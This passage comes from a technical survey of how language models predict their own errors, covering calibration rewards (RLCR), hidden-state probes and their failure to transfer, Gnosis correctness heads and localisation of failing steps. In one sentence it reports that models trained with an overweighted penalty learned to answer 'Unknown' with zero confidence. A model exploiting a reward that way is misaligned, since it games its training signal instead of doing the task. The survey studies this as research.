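where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and one given with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore scores highest by stating its true chance of being right and choosing the answer most likely to be right.

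Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the first z, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p). An honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, while deliberate nonsense with zero confidence would earn 0. Doubling the squared error causes a milder form of this problem. The best expected reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better on those questions by giving nonsense with zero confidence.

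Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported both effects in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied articles, with some of the articles removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
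| Right answers minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared-error term in the reward cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by less than a sixth on easy ones, as the formula predicts. Some models trained with such rewards learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

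Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several ways of scoring answers from a model trained only to answer correctly. They trained on a similar version of HotpotQA and also tested on six other datasets.

| Source of the confidence score | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no calibration reward | 0.50 | 37% | 0.50 | 46% |
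| Linear probe | 0.55 | 10% | 0.53 | 38% |
| Separate fine-tuned model | 0.66 | 7% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 36% | 0.60 | 42% |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 3% | 0.68 | 21% |

As in Kapoor and colleagues' results, the probe did worse than a model whose features could change. On HotpotQA, RLCR's advantage was in calibration, since the plain token probabilities ranked answers slightly better. On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers best, though its calibration error of 21% is still large. But after training on mathematics, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.78 for the separate model.

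Reinforcement learning can also leave a model using only a few confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before reinforcement learning, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model almost never outputs a confidence of 0.3, training has few chances to reward it for doing so. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise.

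They therefore added an initial stage of supervised training, using 50 sampled answers to each question. The target confidence is halfway between the share of those answers that were right and the grade of the particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The training examples are spread evenly across confidence levels. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, the subject of the training, and eight others.

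| Training | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, calibration error | Other, AUROC | Other, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 34.4% | 0.657 | 46.9% |
| Supervised only | 0.799 | 14.2% | 0.612 | 25.5% |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 14.5% | 0.694 | 31.2% |
| Supervised, then RLCR | 0.863 | 8.6% | 0.713 | 18.2% |

On these benchmarks, RLCR alone ranked answers better than the untrained model, even though AUROC stayed flat during training. Outside mathematics, supervised training alone nearly halved the calibration error but made ranking worse. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, which could help when a right answer follows from a faulty argument.

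## Probes on hidden states: what they add and whether they transfer between tasks

A probe on a frozen language model takes almost no extra computation to run, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. The probe is useful only if those states contain information about errors that the model's output lacks. It also has to stay accurate on questions unlike its training data, since few users will grade a new set of answers for every task.

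### Fitting a probe

A language model computes one hidden state per layer for every token. A 32-layer model that processes 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, and a probe usually reads only one.

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, and mark each answer i as right (z_i = 1) or wrong (z_i = 0).
2. Save the hidden state h_i for each answer at one layer and one token.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

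   −Σ [z_i ln c_i + (1 − z_i) ln(1 − c_i)] + λ · |w|², where c_i = σ(w · h_i + b).

4. Repeat with other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that works best on a separate validation set.

The first term of the formula is the cross-entropy loss, and the second penalises large weights to limit memorising. The validation set matters because there may be hundreds of combinations, and the one that scored best on the test set would have done so partly by luck.

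*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) showed how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the layer it reads. The probe, SAPLMA, is a small nonlinear network with three hidden layers that predicts whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on simple statements about five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 83% with hidden states from layer 16 of 32 and 71% with those from the last layer. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and measured 83% and 73%. Asking the language models directly whether the statements were true gave an accuracy of only about 56%.

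The best layer to probe can change with the text. Azaria and Mitchell probed OPT-6.7B on statements it had written itself and got an AUROC of 0.76 from its last layer and 0.66 from its middle one. In Di Cicco's experiment on code, the choice among layers 29 to 36 hardly mattered, with validation scores all between 0.873 and 0.878.

The token at which a probe reads the hidden state determines what information it can use. A language model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at the end of the question contains nothing about the particular answer it will write. The state at the end of a long answer can contain that information, but the response may be about something else by then. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore read the hidden states at the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed.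 If a model names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city, the exact answer is "Hartford". They used a language model, prompted with a few examples, to find these tokens in each response.

The table shows some of their AUROCs. The output column gives the best of six scores based on token probabilities or on P(True). WinoBias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about jobs to decide whom a pronoun refers to.

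| Model and data | Best output score | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token written | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
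| Llama 3 8B Instruct, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes worked best in every comparison when they read the hidden state at the exact answer. For Llama on mathematics, a probe there did better than the model's own probabilities, while a probe on the last token did worse, so the choice of token can determine whether a probe appears to add anything.

The probe's advantage over the output was largest on WinoBias, where it was already large before the model generated any text. A model that follows a stereotype may be confident and wrong, and the probe could detect these errors by learning to recognise sentences that go against the stereotype. On trivia, the advantage of Llama's probe was only 0.04.

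### Hidden knowledge

The probe in this comparison learned from graded answers to many questions, and some of its lead could come from recognising hard questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoid this by comparing answers to the same question. They measure how well a model knows a fact by how often a score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

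Suppose the question is who wrote a certain novel, and the candidate answers are two wordings of the right name and three wrong names. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If the right answer scores higher in three pairs using the model's token probabilities and in five using a probe, K is 0.5 for the token probabilities and 0.83 for the probe. The full measure averages this fraction over different wordings of the question.

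By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal features has a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities. K works like AUROC computed over the candidate answers to a single question. A score that reflects only the question's difficulty cannot produce a high K, because it gives every candidate the same value.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had a language model grade them. They then compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of the answer's text, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe had the highest K for all three models. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14%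 higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and in 9% of questions the probe scored it above every wrong one. In those cases, the model's hidden states distinguished the right answer from the alternatives even though the model had never written it.

This also limits the practical benefit. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's usual answer. A further 40% improvement was not possible because the right answers the probe would have chosen were never sampled.

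The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on graded answers and the three output scores were not. It was also trained on other questions about the same four relations, so it could have learned, for example, which record labels are often the right answer. The definition requires a probe to beat every possible output score, and a trained combination of output signals would be harder to beat than these three.

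### Comparisons with stronger output scores

Results differ on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) answer "Mostly Not" after testing 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. Using 50 labelled questions, they averaged the hidden states of right answers and those of wrong answers, then scored each new answer by how far its hidden state lay along the direction between the two averages. This simple method performed as well as a logistic-regression probe.

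They compared the direction with two ways of reading the model's choice from its output. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model assigns each letter a probability. Cloze scoring uses the probability of each option's text, which depends on the option's wording as well as its truth. On three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons. It lost to the best lettered score in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. With 200 labelled questions, a gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points remained.

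A study that used only the weaker baseline would have reached the opposite conclusion. *Correctness Is a Direction*, which appears to be an earlier draft, used only that baseline, with five models, and argued that hidden states contain a signal absent from the output probabilities. The version posted on 6 October 2026 adds the lettered comparison and reverses the argument.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, was an exception. The direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction computed from the answers without their questions kept 96% of the original direction's accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about whether a text is true that smaller models fail to use when they choose an answer.

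The multiple-choice format may explain much of the disagreement with *Inside-Out*. The prompt contains all the options, so the model can compare them before giving its letter probabilities. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, the model had to recall an obscure fact, and even P(True) scored one candidate at a time.

The most direct way to measure what hidden states add is to train one predictor on output signals alone and another on both output signals and hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* reports this comparison for a Qwen model and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On recall of security identifiers, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little left to gain on that task, because a predictor given only the identifier in Qwen's answer could detect Qwen's errors with an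 AUROC of 0.983.

Other 2026 results also suggest that raw probe scores overstate what the hidden state adds. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe's signal across 14 models. The size of the remaining signal depended on the model's design and training, and other ways of reading the output did not recover that signal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted which answers were right with accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, such as the question's category, but this gain was within the variation between test runs.

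### Errors that the model can notice

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also distinguishes predicting a right answer from predicting a refusal. Refusing is the model's own behavior, so something in its hidden states must determine it. Whether an answer is right also depends on the world, and the model might not represent correctness at all.

The same distinction matters for *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether that answer was right, and gave a second answer. The researchers fitted probes to the hidden state at the line break just after the first answer. The model computes this state before it reads the request to check.

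| What the probe predicts | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will accept its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer will be right, after a wrong first answer | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The baselines in the first two rows combine stated confidence, token probabilities and the actual grade of the answer. For wrong answers, token probabilities alone were no better than guessing. Stated confidence therefore leaves out much of the information in the hidden state about the model's later verdict.

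These two rows do not measure how well the probe detects errors. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would still miss most errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's eventual verdict, so a user could get much of the same information by asking the model to check its answer, without access to its hidden states.

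The bottom row is better evidence that the hidden states contain information the output lacks. After the model had decided to change a wrong answer, nothing in its output predicted whether the new answer would be right, but the probe could predict this weakly. That test had only 856 cases. The same probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.774 against 0.568 for the baseline, and on Gemma's judgements about pairs of sentences, scoring 0.862 against a baseline near chance.

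Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this hidden state. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the model could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the line-break state had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Probes could also detect the signal at some later tokens where restoring the state made no difference, so a successful probe does not prove that the model uses that signal.

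### Failure on new datasets

Azaria and Mitchell had already tested on whole topics held out of training, but they made most of their false statements by putting a random wrong value into a true sentence, for example by giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. A probe could do well on these by detecting text to which the model assigned a very low probability. On statements written by OPT-6.7B, accuracy with the usual cut-off of 0.5 fell to 62%. Moving the cut-off to about 0.87 raised it to 71%, so part of the drop came from poor calibration.

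Servedio and colleagues built harder tests by having the model score every alternative value in the dataset for each true statement and favouring false versions that it found plausible. They dropped facts whose true version the model ranked as unlikely, since it could hardly be expected to recognise a fact it hadn't learned. They also collected the models' own answers, which are closer to the errors users would see. The earlier findings held up only in part, and probes still had difficulty transferring to model-written answers.

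*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), whose detectors did no better than chance on new data, traces the problem to one dataset, RAGTruth. The dataset contains answers from three tasks in which the answer should follow from supplied text. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP is a more elaborate detector that uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens.

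| Task in RAGTruth | Answers with unsupported content | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.656 | 0.395 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.690 | 0.636 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.638 | 0.577 |
| All three together | | 0.795 | 0.732 |

Both detectors did better on the whole dataset than on any of its parts. This can happen when error rates differ between tasks. Suppose one task has 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and another has 60 right and 40 wrong. A score that depends only on the task, and is higher for the second, has an overall AUROC of 0.71, although it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either task.

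*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that a rule marking every data-to-text answer as wrong and every other answer as right had an AUROC of 0.712, slightly above SAPLMA's 0.704. The data-to-text prompts are in JSON, and a linear probe on the hidden states could separate them perfectly from the other prompts. A probe trained on all of RAGTruth could therefore take a shortcut and learn to detect JSON instead of errors.

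The RAGTruth probe had an AUROC of 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The mix of tasks in RAGTruth cannot be the only cause of this low score, because a probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering part scored 0.509. Both probes used the layer that had worked best on all of RAGTruth, and a different layer might have transferred better.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes transfer among ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, turning an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. But on a new dataset, the probe rarely had a higher AUROC than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. What transferred may have been little more than the model's confidence, which can be measured from its output without a probe.

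Probes did transfer between some datasets that require similar skills, such as those testing factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles) and those testing common-sense reasoning. This fits the results of Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes were trained on trivia questions and also predicted correctness on questions about birth years and city locations, but not on school mathematics.

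### Predicting whether code will work

Di Cicco's probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 from the prompt alone, clearly outperforming a simple predictor based on prompt length. More flexible length-based predictors did no better than the simple one. But the programming tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the experiment controlled only for length. The probe could have scored well by recognising difficult problems, which another model might also do from the wording. The experiment covered a single model and did not test transfer to another dataset.

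Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separate the difficulty of a problem from the quality of a program. They sampled up to ten programs for each problem from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Across all programs, a probe on Qwen's hidden state before it wrote any code had an AUROC of 0.891, about the same as a probe on its hidden state while it judged the finished program (0.886). Among programs for the same problem, the first probe scored 0.514, because its input was the same for each program, and a probe on the last token of the code scored only 0.620.

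Most of the signal for Qwen was therefore about the problem rather than the individual program. Such a probe can help choose which problems need testing, but it is little use for choosing the best of ten programs for one problem. With gpt-oss, a probe on the last token of the code did distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.781, but the AUROC fell to 0.623 on a new programming language.

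Campos and colleagues tested transfer between Python, C++ and Java, and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, to BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. Their confidence score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct.

| Model and signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
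| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder, linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder, subspace probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.642 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss, linear probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss, subspace probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.803 | 0.638 |

In the language they were trained on, the probes clearly outperformed confidence. In a new language, gpt-oss's linear probe lost all of that advantage and Qwen's lost most of it. The probes' scores dropped on BigCodeBench partly because its tasks are harder to judge. Even a linear probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 for Qwen and 0.649 for gpt-oss.

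The subspace probe is meant to read only the part of the hidden state that controls the model's judgement. The researchers run the model on two programs, copy part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and check whether the second verdict changes to match the first. They learn which six directions in the hidden state make this work, then fit a probe to the values along those directions alone. They hope that features the model uses will transfer better between tasks than features that merely correlate with correct answers.

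The subspace probe transferred better than the linear probe in one case. When the task was to predict whether Qwen's own verdict on a program was right, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668 in a new language, while the subspace probe's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. A probe using six random directions did much worse. With gpt-oss, the subspace method had no clear benefit, and at some layers the learned directions controlled the verdict almost perfectly but predicted its accuracy no better than random ones. Both of Qwen's verdict probes from LiveCodeBench scored slightly below chance on BigCodeBench.

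### Separate signals or dataset cues

Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* instead suggests that probes learn cues specific to a dataset, such as the format of the prompt. Under either explanation, a probe should fail on a very different task. But if two datasets need the same skill and differ in those cues, a probe should transfer between them only if it relies on a skill-based signal.

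The results on factual recall favour the explanation that the signals are separate. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the directions from their three knowledge benchmarks agreed with one another, while the direction from TruthfulQA was nearly at right angles to them. The failure to transfer between RAGTruth's questions and SQuAD favours dataset cues as the explanation, because both involve answering from a supplied text. Differences in what the two datasets count as an error could also contribute.

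A signal for factual recall might also depend less on truth than it seems to. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about the subject. A model that gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey is drawing on real associations between the two, so its hidden state may look much as it would for a right answer. An invented fact about an unfamiliar person is easier to detect. Orgad and colleagues' results fit this account. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

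A probe that compares answers to the same question cannot rely on cues such as dataset, format or difficulty, because these are the same for every answer. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, and accuracy rose on trivia, WinoBias and mathematics. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model did not favour the right answer. But these probes were trained on the same task they were tested on. Repeating the test with a probe trained on another dataset would show whether the part of the signal that concerns the answer itself transfers.

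## Gnosis and robot monitors: predicting failure while the output unfolds

A probe on a short answer or a finished program gives one score for the whole output, and the correctness label applies to that same output. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a robot may move for a minute before it drops a cup. Stopping a failing attempt early saves computation and, with a robot, can prevent damage. The head should therefore give a score at every step, although the label usually records only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

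The simplest solution is to copy the final label to every step. If a model reasons correctly for five steps, makes a sign error at the sixth and ends with a wrong answer, all its steps are labeled "wrong", including the five correct ones. This is sensible because the head, as with P(IK), learns the share of similar attempts that succeed. Its score at each step therefore forecasts the outcome, and a low score does not mean that the latest step was wrong.

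More exact labels require more computation. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) stops a model partway, samples several continuations from that point and trains a probe to predict the share that reach the right answer. With 16 continuations at each of ten points, labelling one attempt would take 160 further partial attempts.

### How Gnosis condenses an attempt

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a correctness head that reads a whole attempt instead of a single token. It uses the last layer's hidden states at every token and the attention maps, which are tables of how much each token draws on each earlier one. For an attempt of 12,000 tokens, each map has 144 million entries, so Gnosis first has to shrink its inputs.

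1. Pool the hidden states along the attempt to 192 positions, and shrink each attention map to a grid of 256 by 256.
2. Summarise the hidden states with a small network that first compares neighbouring positions and then combines all of them.
3. Summarise each attention map with a small image network and with fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. Then combine the summaries across layers.
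4. Join the two summaries and turn them into a score between 0 and 1.

The head has about 5 million parameters, and its running time does not grow with the length of the attempt. It took about 25 milliseconds per attempt, whether the length limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. A reward model (a model trained to score answers) with 8 billion parameters took 930 and 2,465 milliseconds, respectively.

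Ghasemabadi and Niu froze each base model and had it attempt about 14,000 competition mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. A program graded the attempts against known answers and discarded any attempt that didn't produce a valid answer. For the largest base model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training the head cost about $25.

### Gnosis against outside judges

The table gives AUROC on new trivia questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer from the text alone.

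| Base model | Gnosis | Better of two 8-billion-parameter reward models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Gnosis scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on competition mathematics for the three Qwen models. For gpt-oss-20B, however, Gemini scored higher than Gnosis on both mathematics (0.92 versus 0.85) and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions (0.78 versus 0.75).

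Gnosis had an advantage over the judges because it learned from thousands of the base model's graded attempts. Some of its lead could come from learning which questions that model tends to get wrong. The comparison also includes neither a text classifier trained on the same grades nor a baseline that uses only the length of the attempt.

Reading more of the attempt helped. On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.87 on trivia, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 for a trained probe on the final answer token. The attention maps helped only with longer reasoning. Adding them to the hidden states raised the mathematics score from 0.92 to 0.95 but left the trivia score at 0.87.

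Gnosis was trained only on complete attempts, but it also worked on partial ones. After 40% of an attempt, it came close to its best accuracy, and on mathematics it matched the other methods' results on complete attempts. A reasoning model may already have stated its answer by then, so this result mixes predicting failure with checking an existing answer. The tests also left out attempts that never reached a valid answer, which are the ones a user would most like to stop early and which made up 36% of Qwen3 8B's mathematics attempts.

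A head trained on Qwen3 1.7B also predicted whether answers from larger models in the same family were correct. On the 4B Thinking model's answers, it scored 0.93 for mathematics and 0.86 for trivia, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for a head trained on the 4B model itself. The models' hidden states have different widths, so the head probably used the small model's features as that model processed the larger one's text. If so, the head didn't need features from the model that wrote the answer. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style.

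### Arithmetic errors inside worked problems

Each step in arithmetic has a right answer, so each step can have its own label. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result. One probe predicted the first digit the model would write, another predicted the first digit of the true sum, and a mismatch between them signalled an error.

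The digits lie roughly on a circle in the hidden states, so one type of probe projects the state h onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit:

digit = 10 · θ / 2π, where θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h).

An angle of 144 degrees, for example, means 4. Most of the error detectors were more than 90% accurate on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sums. The probes probably don't do the addition themselves, because probes could recover the two numbers being added at layer 5 but the true sum only in the last layers. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine a partial result that the model has computed but fails to use fully.

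They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to addition steps in GSM8K word problems. Accuracy was about 85%, nearly the same as for detectors trained on those steps. Heads trained on trivia had transferred poorly to GSM8K, but the change here was much smaller because the operation was still addition, the probe still read the equals sign, and the model had to write every step in a fixed format. Such a detector also cannot catch errors where the model added when it should have subtracted.

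### Finding the step that lost the answer

Most reasoning steps have no answer key. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore define the failing step through sampled continuations. If V_t is the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer, the best value still to come is

V*_t = max over t′ ≥ t of V_t′.

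The failing step is the first one at which V* is 0.1 or less. Suppose a wrong attempt has these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| V* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is step 4. Step 2 does not count, because the attempt had recovered by step 3. If V* is 0.1 or less from the start, the problem is too hard for the model. If V* never falls that low, the attempt is a near miss, and trying again might work.

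Subhnil and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. A head trained on final labels copied to every step had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, only slightly above the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text. They counted a wrong attempt as missed if its final score was at least 0.5. For the larger model, the head missed 47% of near misses, but 81% of attempts in which one step had ended any chance of success and about 80% of attempts at problems too hard for the model. A model may look much the same to the head whether the line of reasoning it has settled on is right or wrong.

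A head trained on the success rates of continuations showed the opposite pattern. Using the same hidden states, it scored an attempt with a failing step above a near miss only 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the first head. The two heads also differed in design and training schedule, so the change in labels may not fully explain the difference.

Neither kind of label was enough to find the failing step reliably. Failing steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through an attempt, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks the same relative position. On 2,289 attempts by the smaller model, a probe trained on the failing step itself never beat this rule in ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step's location.

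Label noise may have hidden more of it, since the labels are estimated at every second step from 4 to 16 continuations each. A head that scores an attempt as it unfolds also can't see later steps, and better labels would not change that. In the table, V is zero at both step 2 and step 4, and only the later recovery shows that step 2 was not fatal.

### Hard questions and bad attempts

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a probe on the first reasoning step predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as well as a probe on the full text. They concluded that models detect their own errors before any appear in the text. Bulut (2026) objects in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that such a probe may only be detecting which problems are hard.

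Some of the pairs that AUROC compares come from the same question, and the rest come from different questions. If λ is the share from the same question, then

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between questions).

Suppose a model gets three of four attempts right on an easy question and one of four right on a hard one. Pairing each correct attempt with each incorrect one gives 16 pairs, 6 of them within the same question. A score that depends only on the question ties on those 6, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. It orders 9 of the other 10 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.9 between questions and 0.75 overall, even though it has no information about how an attempt is going. With one attempt per question, λ is zero, and AUROC doesn't directly test whether the score can separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

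Bulut rebuilt an earlier probe that used only the first four tokens. It scored 0.849 overall, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on how often other attempts at the same problem succeeded reached 0.873.

Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For some models, wrong attempts tended to get worse scores, but the difference was too small to be of much use. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B at each problem gave a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

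### The looped-model study

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on Ouro-RLTT, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin first published the study in July 2026 and rewrote it in November after finding that 56% of the answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before the probe stopped reading. The new tests used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded any attempt that had already given an answer.

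The task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. On the first 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Token probabilities are a weak baseline, however, because they contain little information about how hard a question is.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder questions and expanded the baseline with six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof.

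| Predictor, second set of questions | AUROC across questions | Right answer scored higher, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether that interval included zero depended on how the program happened to split the questions for cross-validation. Within questions, the hidden states did clearly better than chance, at 74% on 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%.

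The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The test across questions had 59 wrong answers and 676 right ones, which form 39,884 pairs. Only 73 of these, or about one in 550, compare answers to the same question. In the rest, the questions differ too, so a baseline that reflects difficulty can often tell the right answer from the wrong one. Signs of how an attempt is going can still help there, but they add less than in pairs from the same question, where the difficulty is identical and only the attempts differ.

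Within questions, the probe seems to detect haste. In 78% of all 237 available pairs, the wrong attempt gave its answer first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, even though it read the text before almost any answer appeared. The signal was also visible in the text, where a simple word-frequency classifier ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe.

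The result may not extend beyond this task and model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of Ouro. Both intervals included 50%.

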